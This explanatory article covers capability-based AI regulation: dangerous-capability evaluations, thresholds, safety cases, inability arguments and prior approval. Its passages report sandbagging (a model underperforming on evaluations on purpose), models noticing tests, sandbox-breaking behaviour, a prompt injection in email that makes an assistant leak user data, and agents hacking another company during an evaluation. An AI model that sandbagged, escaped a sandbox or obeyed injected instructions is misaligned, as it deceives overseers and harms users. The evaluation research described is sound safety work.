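# Capability-based AI regulation: conditions on development and release tied to what a model can do

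## What capability-based regulation is

Capability-based regulation of artificial intelligence makes a developer's duties, or its permission to train or release a model, depend on what the model can do. Such rules target frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. For example, a company might have to guard its model far more closely once tests show that the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, while the developer of a weaker model would have no duties under the same rule.

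Many other AI rules apply to a use, such as hiring or medical diagnosis, rather than to the underlying model. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) objected in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that a model with dangerous enough abilities could pose a risk even in a field that looks safe. A regulator who looked only at stated use would rate a coding assistant for web designers as low-risk, even if the same model could also break into a hospital's computers.

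"Capability" here means what a model can do with suitable tools, prompting and effort, whether or not it does so by default. *Safety standards*, an early forum proposal, defines a model as having an ability if someone with unrestricted access could get that behaviour out of it without spending more than a stated sum. Under this definition, a chatbot whose filter blocks slanderous poems can still write them, because removing the filter would cost almost nothing. The proposal bases the sum on what people would have reason to spend. Without a limit, the definition would cover nearly any ability, since one could train it into the model with enough money.

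### The four parts of a rule

A capability-based rule needs an ability of concern, a way to measure it, a level that counts and a consequence. Suppose a legislature passed the following rule, which is invented:

> A developer must give an independent laboratory a copy of each new model with its refusals and filters switched off. The laboratory gives the model standard hacking tools and has it attack, without human help, twenty test networks that resemble those of mid-sized companies. If the model takes control of five or more, the developer may not offer it to the public until it has safeguards that keep customers from using it for such attacks.

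The ability of concern is breaking into company networks unaided. The measurement consists of the twenty networks, the tools and the unfiltered copy. The threshold is five, and the consequence is a ban on public release until the safeguards work. A condition like this, which a developer must meet before going ahead, is called a gate.

The kind of rule depends mostly on the consequence it attaches to a test result. A rule that only required the developer to publish the score would be a disclosure law. The legislature could also order further tests or restrict the model to vetted customers. *Safety standards* lists many possible rules of the form "labs must not do x until y". Here x might be giving the model write access to the internet or training another with ten times the computation, and y might be that some months have passed or that a round of adversarial testing has found no hazards.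 *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, September 2023) is at the severe end. It proposes that a developer whose model fails its tests should stop training and deploying it, and that rival developers should also pause work on similar models. One of the proposal's four versions would make this a legal duty.

Choosing which ability should trigger regulation is hard because almost any skill can be used to do harm. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) suggests criteria for "tripwires", the abilities that should trigger costly safeguards. The ability must have a plausible path to harm, and the potential damage must be very large: a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion, or at least a non-trivial chance of losses above $100 billion. The necessary safeguards must also be difficult to put in place, since developers can adopt easy ones right away without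 a rule about thresholds. Fraud might not meet the damage criterion, because banks might spend more on detection after the first incidents and keep losses below that level. Two of Karnofsky's six tripwires concern network attacks: a dramatic boost to the cyber operations of a moderately resourced state, and dramatically faster discovery or exploitation of valuable, unknown software flaws. Success on five of twenty test networks is only a rough measure of either ability.

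Evaluators have to measure dangerous capabilities indirectly, because they can't let a model attack a real hospital to see whether it succeeds. *Declare and Justify* (2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators work out how a future system could cause harm, identify precursor abilities that should appear before the dangerous one, design safe tasks that require those precursors, and try to get the model to perform them. If the model ever succeeds, the developer stops until it has adequate precautions. The procedure assumes that the precursors appear early enough for someone to notice and act before the dangerous ability develops. That assumption would fail if a model improved in one jump.

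Karnofsky would base the easy-to-run tests on what he calls limit evals, the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run, such as having a model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a biological weapon. A model that fails an easy prerequisite should also fail the limit eval. A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless in practice, but no further practical test could show this, so he would have the developer treat the danger as real.

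### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

The "level that counts" can refer to any of three quantities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the standard account of how they differ.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that society will accept. Other industries have them. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

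A capability threshold is a level of ability at which new duties or restrictions begin, like the five networks in the invented rule. It is a less direct measure of danger than the probability of a catastrophe, because harm also depends on how many people want to cause it, what other resources they have and how well their targets are prepared. Its advantage is that testers can observe what a model does, while they can only estimate that probability.

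A compute threshold is a line at some amount of computation used in training, which engineers count in floating-point operations; the European Union's AI Act has one at 10²⁵. Computation is a rough guide to ability and a rougher one to risk, but a developer knows the figure early and can forecast it before training begins. Koessler and colleagues therefore give compute one job, which is to pick out the models that deserve a closer look and some early precautions. They would not let it settle whether a developer may go ahead. (Whether it does even the filtering well is a matter of dispute.)

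On this account, the three measures work together, and a risk model links risk to capability by mapping the steps through which a capability could lead to harm. Regulators or companies first state the risk they will accept, then trace the paths to harm, then look for the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit.

Suppose, for illustration, that society will accept at most 0.01 additional cyber disasters a year from any one model, or one a century. Let N be the number of serious attempts each year, p the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model, and q the chance that it succeeds with the model. The model then adds an average of N × (q − p) disasters a year. If there are twenty attempts a year, q − p can be at most 0.01 ÷ 20 = 0.0005, or one extra success in 2,000 attempts. The difference q − p is a simple measure of uplift, the help that attackers get from the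 model beyond what they could get elsewhere.

The remaining step is to find the test score that corresponds to that much uplift. If experts judge that models that break into fewer than five of the twenty test networks provide less uplift than that, five becomes the capability threshold. Safeguards can raise the tolerable uplift. If they keep nine in ten attackers from using the model, only two attempts a year benefit from it, and the tolerable uplift rises to one extra success per 200 attempts. Rules that permit a more capable model if it has stronger safeguards are based on this reasoning.

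The calculation depends on the estimated number of attempts, which no test of the model can check. If there are 200 attempts a year instead of 20, the tolerable uplift is ten times smaller. Estimating uplift from test scores is no more reliable. Koessler and colleagues concede that there are few past incidents to learn from, so estimates lean on modelling and expert judgement. They also concede that the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. They therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. In 2024 they also complained that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to disaster and neglected how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict.

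### Where the tests came from

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do things that would help cause severe harm. The practice is only a few years old. METR, then a team called ARC Evals within the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, examined OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their wider release and published an account on 17 March 2023. It tested whether the models could acquire resources and copy themselves, and according to Alaga and Schuett it concluded that the versions it tested had no such dangerous abilities. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked people not to say that it had "audited" either model, because it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and without the access that a proper evaluation needs, and because nobody had formally expected its findings to inform the decision to release.

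Shevlane and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academics, turned the practice into a general proposal two months later. Their central distinction is between dangerous-capability evaluations, which examine what a model is able to do, and alignment evaluations, which examine what it is inclined to do. They listed nine abilities to look for: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is under test) and self-proliferation. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it acts against its developer's intentions. Their examples of extreme harm were tens of thousands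 of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most thresholds are still based on this rule.

The idea of tying legal duties to such tests developed alongside the tests, partly in informal writing. *Safety standards*, written after GPT-4's release, already paired a "triggering condition" with a set of obligations that a national agency would enforce. That autumn, Alaga and Schuett found only one introductory paper on dangerous-capability evaluations, one paper that built a regulatory regime around them, and a few forum posts. Experts supported the evaluations despite the limited research. In a survey Alaga and Schuett cite, 98% of 51 experts agreed that leading laboratories should run them, and 93% that laboratories should pause development if the results were bad enough. In the same month as Alaga and Schuett's paper, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) provided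 a template for company safety frameworks and described them as practice for later regulation.

### The stages at which a rule can apply

The invented rule applies at public release, one of six points at which a legislature could place a test or a gate. The choice of point affects what testers can know and what the rule can still prevent.

| Stage | Evidence available | What a rule can still prevent |
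|---|---|---|
| Before training | Weaker models, forecasts from them, planned computation | The creation of the model |
| During training | Tests of the unfinished model at intervals | Further growth in its abilities |
| Internal deployment | Tests of the finished model | Misuse by staff, or harm by the model inside the company |
| Limited release | The same tests, and the behaviour of a few known users | Misuse by the wider public |
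| Public release | Monitoring of many users | Continued misuse, since the developer can withdraw the model |
| Publication of weights | Everything learned up to then | Nothing once the files are out |

A trained model's weights are its numerical parameters. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can run and alter the model. Alaga and Schuett point out that the developer can then no longer restrict access if a dangerous ability is discovered. Outsiders most easily overlook the internal deployment stage. Shevlane and colleagues suggested that even a coding assistant for a company's own engineers might need testing before use, in case it could insert subtle flaws into their code.

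One ability can call for different measures at different stages. In METR's example, a developer whose model could increase the risk from biological weapons needs strong protection against theft before building the model, and needs monitoring and usage restrictions before anyone, including staff, uses it. A rule that requires only one test, on the day of release, would also miss improvements discovered later. Shevlane and colleagues note that GPT-3 had existed for many months when researchers found that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly raise its performance.

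### Who has to prove what

Suppose that under the invented rule a model breaks into three of the twenty networks. A critic argues that it would break into seven with better tools, but nobody has tested this. Whether the model can be released depends on who bears the burden of proof, even though the test, score and threshold are the same either way. If the regulator must show that the model is dangerous, it has not done so and the release goes ahead. If the developer must show that the model is safe, the release waits until someone has answered the critic.

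*Safety standards* would require the developer to give the regulator a satisfactory argument that the system is safe. A structured argument of this kind is called a safety case, and one that rests on the model's lack of dangerous abilities is called an inability argument. The proposal also describes a halfway arrangement, in which a developer that believes its model falls below the threshold may release it without the extra checks, but pays a fine if the model later turns out to be above it. This gives the developer a reason to look hard for dangerous abilities, or to take the precautions anyway. However, the fine comes after the release, which may be too late for the gravest harms.

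### Four positions and what divides them

Supporters of prior approval want a developer to obtain permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. They draw on the licensing option in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) and the binding standards proposed in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy (SSP)* (2023). METR and others would let development continue as long as safeguards stay ahead of the abilities that tests reveal. Another camp would have national-security agencies review the most capable models, because those agencies know most about the people and states that might misuse them. Opponents of all such conditions would rely on disclosure and audits or on rules for particular uses. Their position follows *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which urged openness and broad consultation.

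Much of their disagreement is about four questions. Can a test show that a model lacks an ability, or only that the testers failed to bring it out? Does measured ability predict harm, given everything else an attacker needs? Should a test result, an amount of computation or a company's revenue trigger a rule, and at which stage? What do such rules cost, and do they reward developers for building safer models or for getting low test scores?

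## How a developer argues that a model cannot do serious harm

Under the invented rule, a developer may release a model that breaks into three of the twenty test networks. But that score alone doesn't establish that the model is safe. The developer also has to show that the test networks represent real ones well, that the testers drew out the model's full ability, and that attackers won't soon get much better results from it. Engineers in other dangerous industries have written such arguments, called safety cases, for sixty years.

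### Safety cases in other industries

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after a fire at the Windscale reactor. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the change as part of a move away from checking whether operators complied with set rules. Regulators instead set a goal, and the operator chose how to meet it and had to argue that it had done so. Britain's offshore oil industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and most recently high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

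A safety case is an argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. This is the usual definition, which comes from a British defence standard, and the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, adopts it for AI in *Safety cases at AISI*. The developer has the burden of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and sketches each for an imaginary chatbot. The scope is use by anyone with a free online account. The objective is to keep the chance that the chatbot causes an event killing 1,000 or more people below one in ten million per year. The evidence includes evaluation reports and the findings of outside testers, and the arguments explain why that evidence is enough.

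To make a safety case, a developer must do more than publish its test scores or show that it followed its own safety policy. It must also justify the policy, for instance by explaining why a model below the policy's thresholds poses no unacceptable risk.

Safety cases are widely used in military aviation. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, cite 2014 evidence that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one standard notation, a flow chart of claims and the support for each. The best-known failure also came from military aviation. After the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006, a review showed how a safety case can turn into paperwork that does little for safety. It is unclear how often this happens. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt safety cases because the idea looks sound, without conclusive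 evidence that it works. Buhl and colleagues write that most practitioners consider safety cases effective, but that the nature of risk makes this hard to test.

### Inability and the other kinds of argument

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) asked what a safety case for an advanced AI system would contain, partly because a proposed California law called for a "positive safety determination" but was vague about the evidence needed for one. They compare the AI system to a robber and a catastrophe to the theft of a diamond, and describe four arguments that the diamond is safe. In an inability argument, the robber is like an infant who can't walk yet, so the diamond is safe wherever it is. In a control argument, the robber is capable but in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, the robber is capable and free but firmly law-abiding. In the fourth, the owner hires a security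 service and takes its manager's word that the diamond is safe, just as a developer might defer to a credible AI adviser.

An inability argument has to hold in every setting where the model could realistically end up, including a stranger's computer with all restrictions removed. This is a lot to claim, but it spares the developer from having to show that refusals, filters and monitors work. Clymer and colleagues rate the argument as strong in practicality, since developers can already run the tests, and in the confidence it can give, but weak in scalability. A model that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities, and its developer could not then honestly claim otherwise. They expected developers to start with inability arguments and move on to arguments from control, trustworthiness and finally deference as models improved. The EU's AI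 Act also leaves room for an inability argument, because it lets the developer of a model above its compute threshold argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

Real cases combine these kinds of argument. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* points out that a developer relying on safeguards against misuse by customers still has to argue that the model cannot cause the harm on its own initiative.

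### The cyber template, step by step

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) sets out an inability argument about cyber-attacks, from the top claim down to individual test results. It calls an objection that could undermine a step a "defeater". The steps below come from the paper, but the model and all its scores are invented.

Suppose a developer wants to offer a new model to the public through its website. Its main claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk. Cyber risk is one part of that claim, alongside biological weapons, loss of control and other risks, and the developer must also argue that the combined risk is acceptable. Goemans and colleagues leave "unacceptable" as a judgement rather than a number, because they think nobody can yet reliably tie test results to a probability of disaster. If they are right, no developer can yet show that it has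 met an objective like Buhl and colleagues' one in ten million.

The developer next separates conventional attacks, which use known techniques, from novel ones. It can test for conventional attacks but not for methods nobody has thought of, so it commits to watching for novel attacks after release, revising the safety case if one appears, and taking the model offline in an emergency. This argument could fail because the damage may come faster than the response, or because commercial pressure may stop the developer from withdrawing its product. If the model is open-weight, the developer can't withdraw it at all.

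For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. Goemans and colleagues rank attackers in seven tiers, from a novice with no technical skill to a state that spends up to a billion dollars on an operation. They propose that the developer examine at least the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated abilities. In their main example, a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with $1,000 and several weeks to spare, looks for flaws in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. The model provides uplift if it moves the attacker up a tier, in this case by letting the analyst work as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. If the model can't provide even that much help, they reason, it is unlikely to enable anything worse.

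That inference is one of the weaker ones in the template, because a tool that is useless to a beginner can still be valuable to a specialist who knows what to ask it. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of uplift misses attackers who stay at the same level of skill but attack more often or on a larger scale. They also note that this step could fail because governments keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer may overlook a risk model unless it consults a national cyber agency.

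The analyst needs to find a flaw and then exploit it. For each ability, the developer assembles proxy tasks, which are safe but should predict success at the dangerous task. These are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver retrieves a string of characters hidden in a test system. In the easiest discovery challenges, the solver looks for a known flaw using a short description, and the hardest involve complex flaws that existing tools miss. Say there are forty of them. To interpret the scores, the developer has people try the challenges with only web search to help. Analysts solve 6 on average and apprentices solve 18. The developer sets the threshold at 14, to be cautious. One defeater is that the developer may have picked challenges its model happens to be bad at. Another is that paid volunteers may not try as hard as real criminals, which would make the human scores misleading.

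The developer then tests the model in several settings. Analysts using it as a chatbot solve 9 of the 40. The developer also runs the model as an agent that works unaided with hacking tools, because an attacker with some skill could build such an agent and do better than by chatting. The agent solves 11 on its own and 12 with occasional hints from a person.

Finally, the developer has to show that these scores aren't too low. Testers might not have tried hard enough, which Goemans and colleagues call prosaic underelicitation, or the model might have underperformed on purpose, which they call sandbagging. Their main remedy for both is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on examples of people solving similar challenges. Testers should keep improving prompts, tools and training until the gains tail off. Suppose that this raises the unaided agent's score from 11 to 13. There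 are still defeaters. Someone else may have better tools and keep quiet about them, a state may own a private collection of software flaws to train on, and the human examples may not suit the way the model works. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought current models very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. Models have since become better at noticing tests: Anthropic's newest ones voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). (Suspicion alone isn't sandbagging.)

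The best score is 13 and the threshold is 14, so the claim of inability holds for discovery, but few reviewers would be comfortable with it. The AI Security Institute says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, because doubts about the tests, the threshold and sandbagging then matter more. With a score of 13, one better prompt would change the conclusion, whereas if the model had solved only 3 challenges, all of these problems together might not have changed it.

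### What sixty failures show

A developer might prefer the simpler evidence that the model never completed the whole attack. Suppose the model makes 60 independent attempts to take over a mock power company's network and fails every time. Its true success rate could still be well above zero.

If a model's chance of success in one attempt is p, its chance of failing 60 times in a row is (1 − p)^60, which equals 5% when p is about 0.049. A model with a higher success rate would fail all 60 attempts less than one time in twenty, so statisticians put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 5% per attempt. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts is a good shortcut for estimating this bound.

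An attacker who can try many times is likely to succeed even if each attempt has only a 5% chance. In 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 55% chance of failing all 60 test attempts and looking harmless, yet an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To bring the upper bound down to 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 attempts without a success. Directly confirming the limit in the earlier example of cyber disasters, one extra success in 2,000 attempts, would take about 6,000.

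More attempts also reduce only the chance that the model failed through bad luck. A model could fail all 3,000 attempts with the same tools even if a better tool would have let it succeed in three attempts out of ten. Failure against one network is also weak evidence about networks that are set up differently.

### The safety margin and when it runs out

Developers can learn more by testing a model on tasks that are easier than the real attack. Clymer and colleagues suggest using components and simplified versions of the dangerous task to see how far the model is from being able to do the full version. They call this distance the margin of safety. Developers need a margin because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, and no test can include tools that don't exist yet.

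A developer can use the margin to estimate when models will reach the threshold. Suppose that the best current model handles hacking tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours, that the threshold is at 8-hour tasks, and that the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every 4 months. (These numbers are invented too.) Getting from 2 hours to 8 takes two doublings, so models will reach the threshold in about 8 months. An approval that also covers the developer's later models has to expire before then.

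How early the developer must start depends on how accurate the measurement was and how long it takes to retest the model and build safeguards. If a new round of tests takes one month and building safeguards takes three, the developer must start no later than month 4. If the testers also underestimated the model, and it can actually do 4-hour tasks, only one doubling is left and the threshold is 4 months away, so the developer would have to start on the day it received its approval.

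A single model that nobody alters won't follow this curve, but users can still get more out of it with better prompts and tools, and its developer may train it further. Buhl and colleagues therefore include a buffer in their sketch of a safety case. The buffer allows for a year of expected progress in prompting and tools and for some additional training. Once it is used up, the developer has to prepare a new case. This works only if the developer can still withdraw the model, so Goemans and colleagues suggest that a case for an open-weight model may need to cover a longer period from the start.

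### The assumptions behind the argument

*Declare and Justify*, by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists what has to be true before failed tests count as evidence of safety. For an existing model there are three assumptions:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the proxy tasks could not do the dangerous thing by some other route.
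- The evaluators have brought out the model's full ability.

Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify all three for misuse by people. Experts can estimate what criminals know, and evaluators can be given better access than criminals have, including a copy of the model that does not refuse requests and that they can fine-tune. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to justify all three for a model that acts on its own, because it might find a route to harm that no human would have thought of.

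If a developer also wants to argue that its future models will be safe, or that it will notice in time if they aren't, Barnett and Thiergart count seven assumptions. Three of these carry the list above over to future threats and to precursor abilities. The other four are:

- The precursor really has to come before the dangerous ability.
- The gap between them, measured in training computation, is wide enough for a test to fall inside it.
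- Evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable, including data and algorithms as well as computation.
- Forecasts made from those inputs are accurate.

The safety-margin example relied on the last of these, because it took the four-month doubling as given. Barnett and Thiergart point out that forecasters have no track record yet and may not have many generations of models in which to build one.

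Small doubts about each assumption add up. Goemans and colleagues admit that their template treats every claim as simply true or false, although a developer would be more confident in some than in others, and they suggest attaching probabilities. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each assumption and the assumptions are independent, the chance that all three assumptions about an existing model hold is 0.95³, or 86%. For all ten assumptions, it is 60%. If any assumption is false, the developer loses its grounds for calling the model safe, though the model may still be safe.

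Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish and justify each of their assumptions, and to have outside experts review them. When the stakes are high, developers would have to stop development unless the assumptions very probably hold. Since Barnett and Thiergart also say that several of the assumptions can't be justified at present, their rule as written would halt work on any high-risk model, which makes it much closer to a moratorium than a disclosure requirement.

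*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) sets out a more flexible standard. A developer would have to substantiate its claim, rely on it only as far as the evidence supports it, and let others challenge and correct it. The evidence required would depend on how severe and reversible an error would be and on what alternatives exist. This burden would be much lighter than Barnett and Thiergart's for a chatbot that sometimes gives bad tax advice, but probably about the same for a model that might help cause a pandemic.

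### Objections from safety engineers

Habli and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, object that frontier AI researchers judge a model's abilities in isolation from any particular deployment, while a safety case is supposed to be about a system in its setting. Their example is a model that helps a non-expert develop a known biological threat. The model can't cause this harm alone, because it also requires a person with hostile intentions and the resources to use the advice. They want arguments about the model to be part of a larger case that also covers the surrounding software, its users and the ethical trade-offs.

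However, an inability argument leaves out the setting deliberately, because if a model is too weak to do serious harm, it doesn't matter where it is deployed. Goemans and colleagues also account for the world outside the model, since their risk models specify attackers, budgets and targets. The objection is much stronger for a model near or above the threshold, because the danger then depends on who can use it and what other resources they have.

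Feakins and colleagues, also at York, make the more damaging criticism that AI developers argue a model is safe because nobody found anything wrong with it at the end. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and test flights only confirm this. The researchers want evidence from the whole life of an AI system, including decisions about training. This would also strengthen inability arguments. A developer that kept dangerous biology out of the training data could explain why its model lacks the ability, instead of only reporting that the model failed some tests.

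The researchers they criticise had already acknowledged part of this gap but had not filled it. Goemans and colleagues wrote that assurances before deployment also matter, but that they had chosen to focus on deployment. The AI Security Institute called the template a proof of concept and said that a full case would also cover matters such as safety culture and staff training.

Feakins and colleagues also found that the template gives no argument connecting its claim about novel cyber-attacks to the evidence for it. The evidence consists of plans for monitoring, revision and emergency shutdown, which might limit the damage from a novel attack but can't show that the model is unable to carry one out. That branch is therefore a control argument, although the case is meant to show inability. The tests can support only the narrower claim that the model can't give much help with known kinds of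 attack.

Their last worry is "paper safety", where a safety case serves only to approve a decision that managers have already made, as the Nimrod review warned. The risk is obvious when the company that writes the case also profits from the release. Clymer and colleagues had proposed that independent experts write a "risk case" against the system and that the regulator weigh the two. Feakins and colleagues reply that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the people who invented them meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't settle whether having experts argue against the system would help in AI, where the developer knows far more about its model than any reviewer does.

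### How long developers could make the argument

When Goemans and colleagues published their template in November 2024, developers mostly justified their releases by arguing that their models were unable to do serious harm. The AI Security Institute wrote that year that tests of ability were enough for some severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of control, because existing models lacked the necessary abilities. Anthropic stopped relying on this argument for help with biological weapons in May 2025.

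A developer can give up the inability argument in two ways. It can announce that it has found a dangerous ability in its model, or it can say that it can't rule one out. In the second case the argument has failed, but nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. The table is based on the companies' own announcements and system cards, the test reports they publish with new models.

| Date | Model | Ability | Developer's position |
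|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Helping people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons | Can't rule it out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Helping a novice to cause severe biological harm (OpenAI's "High" level) | Can't rule it out |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber-attacks at OpenAI's "High" level | Can't rule it out |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Cyber-attacks that cause serious damage | Has it, if safeguards are off |
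| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Cyber-attacks at OpenAI's "Critical" level | Has it |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Helping someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon (CB-1) | Has it |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Replacing the rare experts needed for a novel weapon (CB-2) | Lacks it, with some uncertainty |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | The same (CB-2) | Threshold not reached |

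The first three entries were precautions. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed them. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" on the same basis. By September 2026 the developers' language was firmer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports the company's judgment that the model has CB-1 capabilities, which are close to what it could not rule out sixteen months earlier. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra came less than two years after the cyber template.

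Releases of such models now depend on safeguards, a shift from arguments from inability to arguments from control that Clymer and colleagues predicted. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that without safeguards, people could misuse Fable 5's cyber abilities to cause serious damage. The company therefore sends queries on some topics to a weaker model, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that safeguards in biology and cybersecurity made it possible to offer Fable 5.2 to everyone. Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, is available to organisations that apply for access.

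Anthropic still argues that its models can't do more demanding tasks. For CB-2, it had people use Mythos 5.2 on hard scientific problems and asked graders to assess their reports. The blogger thezvi quotes the results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one exercise, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept overestimating how new its ideas were. Thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but asks what score would have been high enough. Goemans and colleagues' template requires the developer to state and defend that score.

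The other disputed case is the automation of AI research. In September Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 remained well below its human researchers, and that METR's outside testing was consistent with this. Thezvi rejects the company's decision that Mythos 5.2 also stays under the relevant threshold, citing a later METR estimate that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. That estimate was for a different internal model, though one of similar ability. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also list revisions to the thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons.

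## The case for requiring permission before training or release

In November 2026, Anthropic concluded from its own evidence that Claude Mythos 5.2 fell short of the company's own CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. No American law required anyone else to agree before the release. Supporters of prior approval think a developer should first have to convince a public authority, as drug and aircraft makers do.

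Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) made a version of this demand in a September letter to Senate leaders, which Consumer Reports, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and many other groups also signed. They want the government to write binding safety standards and independent experts to examine models before a company deploys them to the public or to its own staff. They do not ask for a licence, but a standard that a model must meet before deployment would have much the same effect.

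### Why permission would come first

The main argument is about harms that nobody can undo. For most products, fines and lawsuits are enough to make companies careful, because a company that causes harm can pay for it. But suppose, using invented figures, that releasing a model would earn its developer $2 billion, with a 1% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the release is a bad bet for society. A company with $100 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion and the release looks profitable. A bigger fine wouldn't help, because the company would already be bankrupt, but a rule that applies before the release could help.

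The developer also knows more about its model than anyone else. ARI complains that the public and lawmakers have no meaningful insight into what these models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments. If a regulator had to prove that a model was dangerous, the company that wanted to sell it would hold most of the evidence.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, describes three problems that make AI models harder to regulate than other software. First, dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add data and computation, but particular skills, such as modular arithmetic or answering questions in Persian, have sometimes improved suddenly, though researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Second, safeguards on a released model are unreliable.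 For instance, hidden instructions in an email could make an AI assistant leak its user's data. Third, models can spread beyond their developer's control. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

A mistake at release may be permanent if an ability can go unnoticed, safeguards can fail and nobody can recall the copies. Anderljung and his co-authors concluded that even requiring a licence to release a model might be inadequate, because thieves can steal it before its release and staff often use it internally first. They suggested also requiring a licence to develop one. To get that licence, a company might have to show that it can protect its models from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new training run.

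Events in 2026 have strengthened the case for an early check. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a wave of bills after OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation that summer. A check at public release isn't designed to prevent harm that a company causes during its own testing.

### The comparison with drugs and aircraft

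Anderljung and his co-authors compare a licence to release a model with the approval of a drug, which a company can sell only after proper testing. They compare a licence to develop a model with the rules for experimental aircraft. In the United States, the builder of such an aircraft needs a special certificate to test it and must fly it under restrictions. Laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens must similarly register with the government and submit to inspections. In both cases the government regulates research because the research itself can hurt people.

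Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds rocket launches and high-risk biological experiments. He proposes that companies first notify the government of frontier training runs. Later they would submit a safety case covering the abilities they expect, their security and their testing plans, and eventually regulators might have to approve each run. Regulators would check the model again at release, when they could use independent tests to authorise it or demand more safeguards.

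The comparison with drug approval works better for release than for training. Before training there is no model to test, so a regulator would have to rely on a forecast of its abilities. Belfield uses computation as a stand-in for those abilities. He assumes that computation will continue to drive progress, and concedes that his proposals would be much less useful if better algorithms changed that. Even at release the comparison is imperfect, because a drug company tests its product against a particular disease, while a general-purpose model has no single purpose to test it for.

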